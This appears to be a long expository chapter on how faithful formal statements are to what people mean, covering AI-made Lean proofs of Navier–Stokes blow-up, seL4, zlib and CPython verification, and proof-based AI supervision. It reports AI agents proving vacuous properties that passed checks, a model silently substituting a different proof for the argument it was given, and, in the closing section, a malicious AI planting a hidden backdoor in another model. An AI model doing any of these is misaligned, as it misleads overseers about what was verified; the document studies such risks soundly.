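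How strongly a successful proof is evidence that the formal statement is faithful also depends on how likely the prover was to prove a faithful statement. Suppose that of 100 formal statements, 60 are faithful, 36 are false by mistake, and 4 are true but far too weak. A prover that can prove every true statement will produce 64 proofs, 6 percent of them of the wrong statement. A prover that can prove the 4 weak statements but only one of the faithful ones will produce 5 proofs, 80 percent of them of the wrong statement. Axiom was closer to the first situation because it had a published proof to follow. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures have been in the second, and they usually find a mistake when AlphaProof settles one of their statements.

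The Hodge conjecture has no published proof to follow, so an AI that proves or disproves the formal statement may only have settled a mistranslation of the conjecture. People need to test the formal definitions before anyone announces a solution.

### How hard the definitions are to judge

Judging the formal statement of the classification takes more skill than judging the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, because a reader of the definitions has to know how group theorists construct the sporadic groups. This still takes far less skill than following 15,000 pages of proof, so the claim that a judge can be less able than the producer holds. Tests reduce the skill needed further, since comparing a group's proven size with a published table requires little group theory.

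The reliability of such judgments is much less certain. Expert reviewers missed unfaithful statements in Formal Conjectures, and nobody has measured the error rate for definitions that run to thousands of lines. Buzzard wrote on Zulip in December 2025 that he had always pushed back against trusting AI to formalize definitions. For the classification, the proof makes up for much of this uncertainty.

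The 5,600 lines of definitions are about 0.01 percent of the length of the proof. A specialist reading one line per minute would take 93 hours to read them, or more than two working weeks. The agents took 24 days for the whole proof, so the reading time is no longer negligible by comparison.

The reading may also need repeating because, as Guu points out, an update to a library can change a definition while every proof still compiles. When Popov and Rastelli moved their library to a newer version of Lean, about 3,800 files changed. Users who keep the old version avoid a new review but miss any corrections. Guu concludes that maintainers who understand the mathematics well enough to judge such changes are now the scarce resource, and that most users will have to trust them.

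## Navier–Stokes: a correct formal theorem and the disputes it leaves open

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether the equations' solutions always stay smooth or can break down. Stating this problem takes little more than undergraduate calculus, whereas stating the classification of finite simple groups takes thousands of lines. The institute also published an official description of what counts as a solution. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof, checked in Lean, that solutions can break down. Mathematicians then disagreed about whether this was the problem they cared about, and whether the accompanying paper contained the proof that Lean had checked.

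### Four statements, any one of which is enough

Let u be the velocity of the fluid at each place and time, and p its pressure. The equations are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side gives the causes of that acceleration, which are viscosity (friction inside the fluid, with strength ν), differences in pressure, and an external force f, such as gravity. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. Viscosity evens out differences in speed, but the term (u·∇)u, through which the flow carries its own momentum, can make them steeper. The question is whether viscosity always prevents a blow-up, in which the speed grows without limit in a finite time.

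Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022). It asks for a proof of one of four statements:

- **A.** In infinite space and with no external force, every smooth initial flow has a solution that stays smooth forever.
- **B.** The same holds for flows that repeat periodically in space.
- **C.** In infinite space, there are a smooth initial flow and a smooth external force for which no solution stays smooth forever.
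- **D.** The same holds for flows and forces that repeat periodically in space.

In A and C, the initial flow must die away quickly at large distances, and only solutions with bounded kinetic energy count. The force in C must also die away at large distances and at late times.

A and C could both be true, because only C allows a force. Solutions might stay smooth without a force but break down under a suitable one. Fefferman writes that he wanted to give "reasonable leeway to solvers" while keeping the heart of the problem.

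C would be trivial if the force f did not have to be smooth. One could take any flow whose speed becomes infinite at time 1, put it into the equation, and define f as whatever is left over. The equation would then hold by definition, but f would usually become infinite too. To prove C, one has to find a flow in which the infinite terms cancel, so that f and all its derivatives stay finite.

### How OpenAI proved C and D

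Most experts ignored the force. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa were the exceptions, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. By 2023 they had proved that solutions to a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can blow up under a force that is not smooth. Tao's *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026) describes their strategy as adding finer and finer corrections to a flow, each making it more singular while barely changing the force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who later released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, used AI to extend the strategy to smooth forces for the Euler equations.

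OpenAI started its own attempt on September 1, after hearing a rumor about this work. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company gave A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once, wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, and finished about 88 hours after the first agents had started. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalize and verify the proof in Lean. Formalizing the proof was faster than finding it, whereas for the Kepler conjecture formalization took more than twice as much work as finding the proof.

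The agents' fluid starts at rest. In OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, a smooth force that acts only in a bounded region, and only for a limited time, produces a vortex that becomes thinner and faster as time 1 approaches. If τ is the time remaining, the radius of its core shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2−h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. The speed grows like τ^(−1/2−h). The kinetic energy of the core is proportional to its volume times the square of the speed, so it behaves like

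$$\left(\tau^{1/2}\right)^2\cdot\tau^{1/2-h}\cdot\left(\tau^{-1/2-h}\right)^2=\tau^{1/2-3h},$$

which goes to zero. When the remaining time shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the speed rises about a hundredfold, but the volume shrinks almost a millionfold.

In the ring where the core meets the calmer fluid outside, sustaining the vortex would take an infinite force. The agents therefore added rapid oscillations to the flow, which redistribute momentum so that the infinite part of the force cancels. A tiny external force starts each oscillation, which the vortex amplifies.

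One flow that blows up does not prove C, because the same force might also allow a different solution that stays smooth. The paper therefore proves that any smooth solution with bounded energy must agree with the vortex until time 1, when the solution's speed would have to be infinite.

Lean's acceptance of the proof establishes that the formal theorem is true. People still have to judge whether the theorem matches C and D, whether C and D capture what mathematicians wanted to know, and whether the paper gives the same argument as the code. They also have to decide who deserves credit, which no formal proof can help with. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had turned to forcing only after hearing of his and Alpöge's progress. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck denied that OpenAI had used their prompts or proofs to prompt its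 models.

### Does the Lean theorem match C and D?

The description of OpenAI's code, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, lists one theorem for infinite space and one for periodic flows, and identifies them with Fefferman's statements C and D. It also points to instructions for running comparator. But OpenAI supplied the challenge files, so a person still has to check that the statements in them match Fefferman's.

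Someone making this comparison should check for two kinds of mistake that would make C too easy to prove. The formal conditions on the force could be too loose. For example, if they required f to be smooth only before time 1, the trick of calling the leftover a force would be enough to prove C. Or the conditions on solutions could be too strict, leaving too few possible solutions to rule out. If a solution's energy had to stay below some number fixed in advance, any initial flow with more energy would prove C without a blow-up.

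An erratum to the official text adds that in the periodic case the pressure must be periodic too. Someone who formalized D without this condition would have to rule out more solutions than Fefferman intended, but the mistake would be harmless because it makes the theorem stronger.

In the comments on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, one reader asked how certain the result was. Another replied that a wrongly coded statement was more likely than a bug in Lean, but presumed that people had carefully checked the statement by then. That presumption is weak evidence, because every reader can make it without anyone having checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) provide better evidence in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They searched the code for mistranslations and found several inside the proof, but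 still grant that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. Comparing the Lean statement with the informal one is also much easier here than for the sporadic groups, since stating C takes only derivatives, an integral for the energy, and some inequalities.

### Is a blow-up with a force what mathematicians wanted?

On the day of the announcement, Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reported that the Clay problem as written was solved, but that many experts think of it as having no force. It predicted that some of them might say OpenAI had used a loophole. Lecture notes from three months earlier, *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), for example, state both possible outcomes in terms of the initial flow alone, with no force.

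The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* went further and treated it as an open question whether a blow-up with a force meets the Clay Institute's criteria, although C and D in the official text explicitly allow a smooth force. It also took OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign that the company had doubts, but OpenAI said it aimed to report on the progress of its models. Fefferman, who wrote the criteria, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

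There is still a good reason to prefer the version without a force, since any singularity would then come from the fluid itself. Fefferman made a similar point about fluids in containers, where a singularity may come from the fluid's interaction with the wall. In unbounded space, he said, "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". Like a wall, even a smooth force is an outside influence. OpenAI's force cannot drive the fluid to infinite speed directly, but it has to start finer and finer oscillations at just the right places and times. The theorem therefore left open whether a fluid could break down without a force.

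This problem differed from a bad translation, because Fefferman had allowed a force on purpose and his text had been public for 26 years. But the agents could work on all four statements at once, and a strong enough search will tend to find the easiest one. So whoever sets such a task has to be willing to accept any outcome it allows.

A new theorem largely ended the dispute on November 20. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster, again with heavy use of AI, proved a blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations with no force and formalized the proof in Lean. They used a computer to construct a flow that almost solves the equations and repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Zero is a smooth force, so this blow-up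 satisfies both the official wording and the version many experts had in mind.

Some mathematicians had wanted more than a solution from the start. In September, Tao wrote that experts already expected a blow-up both with and without a force, and that solving the problem is only a stand-in for the real goal of understanding. A declaration initiated by 25 Fields Medalists, which Bastounis and colleagues quote, makes the same argument about AI in mathematics generally. No choice among A to D would provide that understanding, which requires an argument people can read and rely on.

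### Does the paper contain the proof that Lean checked?

Mathematicians used to write a paper first and formalize it later, if at all. Fortnow observes that Lean now works as a time-stamp, which lets people claim a theorem before they can explain it. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean-verified proof for the Euler equations on August 22, but Buckmaster called the first written version he received "the most horrendous I have ever read". They then spent weeks making it readable. When the prose and the code develop separately, the prose can end up not matching the code.

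Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with a small example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The claim is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, based on the factorization

$$p(x) = (x-1)(x+1)^2,$$

and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The factorization fails at x = 0, where p is 1 and the right side is −1. Even if it were correct, the factor x − 1 would be negative for x below 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that uses the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might conclude that the original proof was right.

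The formal proof can differ from the written argument because the AI revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel checks only whether the code proves the theorem. The AI has to depart from a wrong argument to succeed, and it may also depart from a correct one if another is easier to formalize.

Bastounis and colleagues found two such departures in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Lemma 8.6 in the paper deals with functions F that repeat in two directions. It reverses a kind of differentiation called N, and bounds the derivatives of the result:

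$$\text{paper:}\ \ \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad\quad \text{Lean:}\ \ \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K\,\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

Here ‖·‖ with subscript Cʳ is the largest value that a function or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. Bounding m derivatives of the result therefore requires m + 4 derivatives of F in the paper and m + 5 in the Lean proof.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. F is a sum of waves with frequencies k. If the first s derivatives of F are bounded, the wave with frequency k has a height of at most about |k|⁻ˢ. Reversing N can multiply this height by |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by another |k|ᵐ. The resulting terms, |k|^(m+1−s), have a finite sum over all frequencies in two dimensions if the exponent is −3 or lower. The exponent is −3 for the paper's s = m + 4 and −4 for Lean's s = m + 5, so the paper's stronger bound holds,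 but Lean has checked only the weaker one. The mismatch does not affect the final theorem, because F has bounded derivatives of every order.

The other departure occurs in the proof that no second solution exists. Let w be the difference in velocity between two supposed solutions. To show that w is zero, both proofs bound the effect of the difference in pressure in a region of size R:

$$\text{paper:}\ \ C\left[\frac{(B+1)B^{1/2}}{R} + \frac{B^{3/4}}{R^{7/4}}\right]$$

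$$\text{Lean:}\ \ C\left[(B^{1/2}+1)\left(\frac{A}{R}+\frac{1}{R^2}\right) + \frac{B^{3/4}}{R^{7/4}}\right]$$

B measures how large w is in the region, and A measures how steeply it varies. The last terms of the two bounds agree, but the Lean bound also depends on A, and Bastounis and colleagues consider the bounds hard to compare. The paper relies on a published theorem about Riesz transforms, operations that help express the pressure in terms of the velocity. The Lean proof needs only an easy case of that theorem and an inequality that bounds a function by its derivative. This inequality introduces A into the Lean bound.

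Bastounis and colleagues argue that the paper needs the same peer review as any other, though they do not claim that anything in it is wrong. The two examples support their argument. Similarly, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture did not confirm the 1998 text. Someone who only wants to know whether fluids can blow up doesn't need the paper, but a mathematician who wants to use the paper's version of Lemma 8.6 elsewhere cannot cite the Lean proof as evidence for it.

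Translating a whole text faithfully is much harder than finding some valid proof of its main theorem. Meta's project on 26 textbooks shows the risk of relying mainly on other AI systems to judge the translations. Meta reported formalizing 56 percent of the chosen statements in one book, but Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, who could not find a single one of those formalizations without a fatal error.

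### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general limit on translation by showing that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem. That problem is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop, and no program can do so correctly in every case.

In their example, a textbook chooses a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation

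$$p(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$$

has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if N exists. For p = x₁ + x₂ − n it does not, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 solve the equation for every n. A careless translator might define N with `sInf`, Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers. For an empty set, `sInf` returns 0. Lean would then accept the remark with r = 1, although the textbook has defined no such number.

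Suppose a translator must always either deliver a faithful translation or correctly report that none is possible. It would then have to decide, for every polynomial, whether N exists. By a classical theorem, any program can be encoded as a polynomial p in at most nine unknowns, so that the equation has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. N then exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.

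Suppose the translator could consult an oracle that solves the halting problem. It could ask whether the program stops on input 0, on input 1, and so on. But if the program stops on every input, the translator would never finish asking. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no cleverer use of the oracle works in every case. They obtain harder and harder problems, with no upper limit, by adding more alternations of "for all" and "there is" to the definition of N.

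This theorem is a worst-case result, like Turing's result about finding proofs. It covers everything that mathematical language can express, including definitions that people would write only to prove such a theorem, so we can infer little from it about how well anyone can translate a particular paper. The limit also applies to human translators, because determining whether N exists is a mathematical problem in any language.

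A translator can avoid the limit by sometimes answering "don't know". It could also add the assumption that N exists to the formal statement. That would change the textbook's claim slightly, but a reader would see what remained to be proved.

The theorem also does not explain the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. "Four more derivatives" is unambiguous, and the Lean code requires five because nothing required the AI to stay close to the paper. When Bastounis and colleagues directed GPT-6 Astra to each of the two passages and asked for discrepancies, it found them in under four minutes. They confirmed its findings by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming work. But people already suspected these two passages, so the result does not show how many discrepancies the model would miss in the rest of the paper, which is more than 160 pages long.

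## Verified software: when the statement describes a real machine

The Navier–Stokes theorem is about a set of equations, and its proof doesn't depend on whether water obeys them exactly. But people who prove a program correct want to know what a particular machine will do. Their formal statement usually has to describe the machine as well as the program, and somebody has to judge whether the description is accurate.

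The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). This is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware and keeps other programs apart, so one bug in it can compromise everything on the computer. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what was, to their knowledge, the first formal proof that a complete general-purpose kernel does what its specification requires.

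### From specification to machine code

The team described seL4 at several levels of detail in Isabelle. The abstract specification defines the effect of every request a program can make, but not how seL4 achieves it. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The next level down is the C program, which the team wrote by hand for speed. A queue of waiting programs, for instance, might be a plain list at a higher level and a chain of memory records pointing to one another in C.

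To connect two levels, the team defined when a state s of the lower level matches a state σ of the upper one, written R(σ, s). It then proved for every operation that

$$R(\sigma, s)\ \text{and}\ s \to s' \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{there is a } \sigma' \text{ with } \sigma \to \sigma' \ \text{and}\ R(\sigma', s').$$

In words, if the two levels match and the lower one takes a step, the upper one allows a step after which they match again. This relation is called refinement. If the levels match at the start, they continue to match after every step, so the C program never does anything the abstract specification rules out. The proof covers every possible behavior of the programs running on top of seL4, including malicious ones.

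Most of the effort went into invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every operation. One is that every reference seL4 might use points to an object of the expected type. The team needed more than 150 invariants, and a new feature can require reproving many of them.

| Level | Size | Proof linking it to the level above | Effort for that proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | | |
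| Executable specification | 13,000 lines | 110,000 lines | 8 work-years |
| C program | 8,700 lines | 55,000 lines | under 3 work-years |
| Machine code | | automatic | 2 work-years to build the tools |

The last link came later. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, explain that the 2009 proof relied on the compiler, which translates C into machine code. They first tried CompCert, a C compiler with its own formal proof of correctness, and the verified kernel promptly crashed. The scripts that assemble the compiled pieces had relied on habits of the previous compiler, GCC. This was easy to fix, but the team decided to check GCC's output directly:

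1. A tool reads the machine code into the proof assistant HOL4 and uses a formal model of the ARM processor to derive what each function does.
2. Other tools convert this description and the meaning of the C function into a common form.
3. Two automatic solvers try to prove that the machine code does only what the C function allows.

This worked for all the C functions in the original proof when GCC optimized the code moderately. With stronger optimization, it worked for 214 of 266 functions. The link is also weaker than the others because Isabelle's kernel does not check the solvers' answers. Philipp's verified checkers have since exposed soundness defects in Z3, one of the solvers.

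The team also proved security properties of the abstract specification. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without authorization, and confidentiality means that it cannot learn data without authorization. Proving integrity took about seven months of work. The team estimates that proving it directly on the C code would have taken ten times as long, but refinement carries the result from the specification down to the code. Confidentiality was harder because, when a specification allows two outcomes, the code may produce either one, and which one it produces could reveal a secret. The team spent another year and a half removing such choices from the specification and repairing the proofs.

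### The price of a verified kernel

Designing and programming seL4 took 2.2 work-years. Proving the C code correct took about 20, including 9 for tools and libraries that others can reuse. The ratio of verification effort to original work is much higher than for the Kepler conjecture. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel of this kind would need only 6 work-years of proof.

The team automatically rechecks the proofs after every change to the code, but repairing them can take a lot of work. One new feature made up less than 5 percent of the code but required about a work-year of reproving. The proofs have grown from 200,000 lines to 1.3 million, according to seL4's *Fact Sheet*. Proofcraft (2026), the company that extends them, completed the proof of confidentiality for current 64-bit ARM processors only in August 2026.

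Testing and student projects had uncovered 16 bugs before the proof about the C code began, and the proof uncovered another 144. In one case, the hardware signaled "no interrupt" with the value 0xFF, but one line of code tested for zero. The first refinement proof also led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, about half of them to correct bugs.

A refinement proof exposes a mistake only if the two levels disagree. Klein and colleagues concede in the 2009 paper that a cynic might say the proof shows only that the program has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is a third as long as the C program when both are in Isabelle's notation, and uses simpler concepts. That makes it easier to judge, but the advantage is small compared with the mathematical examples. The reader of the four color theorem has to judge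 less than half a percent of the proof, while the abstract specification of seL4 is about 2.5 percent of the original proof. The specification is also more than half as long as the C source, which a reviewer could have read instead.

### What the proofs take for granted

The seL4 project publishes its assumptions, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* describes them for readers who know nothing about formal proof:

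- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines on ARM, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and controlling the hardware, are correct.
- **Hardware.** The processor behaves as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions.
- **Caches and address tables.** The code that manages these fast hardware stores works and doesn't disturb the rest of the kernel.
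- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines correctly load seL4 and bring it into a valid initial state.
- **The kernel's own memory access.** The team listed conditions under which memory behaves normally and proved that seL4 meets them. Nothing in the proof forced the list to be complete.
- **Devices.** No device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel.
- **Hidden channels.** For confidentiality only, the model includes every way in which information can leak. The project says this is false, since the model leaves out timing.

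Further proofs could remove some of these assumptions. Other groups have verified assembly code, and the seL4 team once verified the design of an earlier version of the boot code. But no proof can remove the assumption about the hardware altogether. Someone could prove that a model of the processor's circuits implements the processor model, but only manufacturing tests and measurements can show whether the physical chip matches the circuit model.

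Klein and colleagues ran into this problem on a development board that kept delivering interrupts the software had switched off. According to their model this could not happen, so the code for handling such interrupts could never run and should have been deleted, but on the board it did run. They could change the model to allow for the fault, but they discovered it by watching the board.

*The Proof*, an older page by Trustworthy Systems, also warns that the formal statement may differ from what people meant.

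### Two old objections

In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer objected to the whole field of program verification because of the gap between model and machine. His article *Program Verification: The Very Idea* distinguishes an algorithm, which is an abstract object, from a program running on a computer, which is a physical process. We can prove theorems about the algorithm, but predicting what the computer will do is an empirical matter, as it is for any physical thing. Fetzer concluded that nobody can verify a running program with the certainty of a theorem.

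Angry computer scientists answered that nobody in the field had claimed otherwise. The logician Jon Barwise replied more calmly in 1989. He treated program verification as applied mathematics, like an engineer's calculation for a bridge, where people prove things about a model and have to justify separately that the model fits the real thing.

Fetzer was right that a proof about a program can't guarantee how a physical machine will behave, and the seL4 project makes the same point on its page about assumptions. But his argument doesn't show how much uncertainty remains. A reviewer of an ordinary kernel also has to trust the hardware, along with thousands of lines of unverified C.

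Nine years earlier, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had raised a different objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, simplify it and use the result, and that nobody will do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull. They added that the specification of a real program would also be long and intricate, that it can't be formally derived from what people want, and that real programs keep changing.

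They were right that nobody would read the proofs for pleasure. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* puts the 2009 seL4 proof at 3,500 printed pages, a stack about half a meter high. But a proof assistant checks every line, so people no longer need to read the proof to trust it. Keeping the proof up to date as seL4 has changed since 2009 has taken a lot of work, but it has been manageable.

Their point about specifications has held up better. A machine cannot judge whether 4,900 lines describe the right kernel, and the social process they admired is still the best way to decide. The seL4 developers test even verified code, partly to find out whether the specification describes what they intended. Years of use by other people test the specification further.

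### Where the bugs were

Several research groups have looked for bugs in verified systems, and their results give some idea of how much Fetzer's gap matters in practice. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and three colleagues at the University of Utah used their tool Csmith to generate random C programs, compiled each with several compilers, and compared the results. If two compiled versions gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong. The team reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers.

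Csmith found errors in the middle stages, which optimize the program, of every other compiler it tested. The seL4 project's overview of its proofs quotes the result for CompCert, where about six years of processor time turned up no such errors. Csmith had earlier found that CompCert produced wrong code because of an early stage that the proof did not cover. The formal description of the PowerPC processor was also wrong. It placed no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits of an instruction, so CompCert, though correct for the processor as described, could produce an instruction that no real PowerPC chip can represent.

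In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues at the University of Washington studied three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Distributed systems run on several computers that have to stay consistent even when messages get lost or machines fail. The team found 16 bugs by reading code and testing. None was in the protocols, which the proofs covered and which are the hardest part to get right. Eleven were in the code connecting the verified part to the network and the operating system, where the developers had made assumptions that real networks and files do not meet. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools.

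seL4's record fits the same pattern. The project reports no violation of the specification in about 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009, despite hundreds of tests for every change and more than a decade of use. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the parts that depend on assumptions about hardware and compilers. These are the project's own figures, and they count only departures from the specification, so code that correctly implements a badly chosen specification would not be counted as defective.

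So checking is reliable for software too, but only for what the formal statement covers. The statement covers only the verified code, and the user also depends on parts of the system outside that code.

### A compression library and its surroundings

By early 2026, AI had made proofs about software much cheaper to write. A general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, into Lean and proved the new version correct. De Moura presented the central theorem in a talk that March. With shorter names and the size limit written as a power, it reads:

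```
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) :
  data.size < 1024^3 →
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

In words, compressing any data smaller than about a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original, whatever the compression level. This theorem is easy to read and clearly useful, but it leaves a lot out. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. It also covers only files that `compress` has produced, while a decompressor on the internet will receive damaged and malicious ones. The translated library passed zlib's test suite, which is evidence about some of what the theorem omits.

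Kiran Gopinathan, who later reduced the Collatz disproof to a short proof of `False`, tested the Lean library with many malformed files. He found no memory errors in the verified code. As in the earlier studies, the faults he found were outside it. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program depends on, and the other let him crash the library's unverified archive reader.

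### A language without a definition

Compression has a short specification because decompression should undo it. But the reference manual for the programming language Python leaves many odd cases open, so in practice CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, defines the language. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean, and they needed a way to show that the copies were faithful.

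An agent rewrites a CPython function line by line, including its error messages. The copy is then tested against the real function on at least 50,000 tricky inputs, and any disagreement means the copy is wrong. An agent states and proves a property of the copy only after it passes this test. A second agent, which did none of this work, looks for faults in all of it. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16 percent of CPython.

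In a first attempt, the agents had to prove at least one thing about every function. They did, and every proof was valid, but fewer than half of the functions passed a separate review. For example, one function counts the numbers in a range such as 1, 3, 5, 7. An agent could prove that if the function returns a number, that number is at least zero, but this is also true of a function that always crashes. A better theorem is that the function always returns the right count, which rules out both crashes and wrong answers. The reviewing agent now checks whether a broken version of a function could satisfy the theorem proved about it.

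Asking this question would also have exposed the weakness of the zlib theorem. It is a practical way to test any specification, because inventing a bad program that meets the specification is often easier than judging whether the specification is complete.

Some proofs were valid and meaningful but still wrong about Python. For example, the copy of a function that writes JSON data assumed that requests for memory always succeed, but a real computer can run out. Andrews and Zhang therefore also test the proved statements against the real program. When a reviewer finds a statement wrong, they withdraw it and everything that relied on it. In one file, the number of accepted functions fell from 34 of 39 to 29 in one round, and later rose to 37.

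The project produced 418 CPython bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the program or corrupt its memory. But the kernel verifies the project's theorems only for the copy. They apply to the original only as far as the copy matches it, and the evidence for that match comes from tests.

### One safety property for every program

Someone who receives programs from others can avoid judging a new specification for each one by requiring the same property of them all. George Necula and Peter Lee proposed this in the 1990s and called it proof-carrying code. The supplier of a program must also provide a proof that it is safe to run, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Proposals to supervise AI by requiring proofs build on the same arrangement.

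Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, built a very small version for Sparc processors. A program is safe if it never executes an illegal instruction and never reads or writes memory outside a given range. To express this, they defined a relation s → s′ between the state of the processor before and after one instruction. They left it undefined for everything forbidden, so a program about to break the rules has no next state. A state s is then safe if

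$$\text{for every } s' \text{ reachable from } s, \text{ there is an } s'' \text{ with } s' \to s''.$$

The recipient inserts the supplied program into the fixed statement "this program is safe", and the supplier provides a proof of that statement. The supplier can use any definitions and lemmas in the proof but cannot change those in the statement. Comparator enforces the same separation for Lean.

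The recipient has to trust fewer than 2,700 lines, compared with 50,000 to 200,000 for systems that ran Java programs at the time. The specification takes up 1,865 of the trusted lines, so the statement is longer than the program that checks the proofs. Nearly 1,500 lines of the specification describe the Sparc processor, and only 105 define safety.

Leaving instructions out of the processor description does no harm, because the checker treats any missing instruction as illegal and rejects programs that use it. Errors in the description can cause problems, as the CompCert case suggests, but people need to review it only once per type of processor and can then judge any number of programs with no further reading. Safety in this sense is a weak property, however, because a program can be safe even if it loops forever or calculates taxes incorrectly.

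In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied a similar idea on a large scale to open-source libraries that Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests by feeding them random inputs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 of these libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal test. They cover 239 of the entry points that OSS-Fuzz tests, for all inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026) puts their total length at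 180 million lines, an average of about 750,000 per entry point.

Stronger properties need longer statements. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove that machine code built from the library behind the messaging app Signal has the promised security properties. One of these is that an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, nearly ten times what Appel and colleagues asked people to trust. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the agents that wrote the proofs could not change them. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the result covers a small program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole library.

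## Proposals to supervise AI by demanding proofs

In October 2026, AI proved that some existing programs are safe in a stated respect. Some proposals go further and would let a powerful AI act only after it has proved that the action is safe. People would have to check the proof, but would not have to understand or trust the AI. These proposals build on the claim that judging work is easier than doing it, which alignment researchers dispute.

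### Evaluation and generation

Jan Leike wrote the best-known defense of the claim that evaluation is easier than generation while working on alignment at OpenAI. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) proposed building an AI that does alignment research while people evaluate its results. This speeds up research only if the claim is true, and Leike thinks it is true very widely. Almost anyone can tell who is winning a football match or which of two phones is nicer to hold, though few people can play that well or build a phone. He also cites NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, where writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12. Separate committees judging the same papers still agreed 77 percent of the time on whether to accept them.

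That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5 percent of them. Agreement also does not show that the committees were right.

Leike acknowledges exceptions to the rule that judging work is easier than producing it. Signing one's name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Work designed to deceive the judge can also be much harder to evaluate than honest work. For example, a malicious AI could plant a hidden flaw in another model just by controlling the random numbers used to train that model, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. Leike leaves open whether judging a program is still easier than writing it when the judge isn't allowed to run it.

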